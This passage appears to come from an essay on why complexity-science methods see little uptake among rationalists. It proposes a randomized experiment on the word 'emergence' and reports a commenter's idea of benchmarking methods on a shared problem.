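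Even a careful analysis could not rule out that people who already disliked talk of emergence were more likely to enjoy the essays. An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could prepare two versions of a paper on complex systems, one that uses the word "emergence" and one that describes the same results without it. They would show each person one version at random and ask how promising the work seemed. If the essays make a difference, the word should lower their readers' ratings more than it lowers other people's. If respondents object to the methods, they should rate both versions poorly.

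A commenter on the 2023 conversation suggested that researchers test several methods on the same problem, in the same computing environment, after agreeing on how to judge the answers. The comparison would show whether complexity science has had few successes or has had successes that people overlooked. If its methods did well and rationalists still ignored them, taste or the essays would become a more likely explanation for the low uptake. The commenter expected the project to take a lot of software engineering, and someone who replied wanted to see it done for questions about AI risk.
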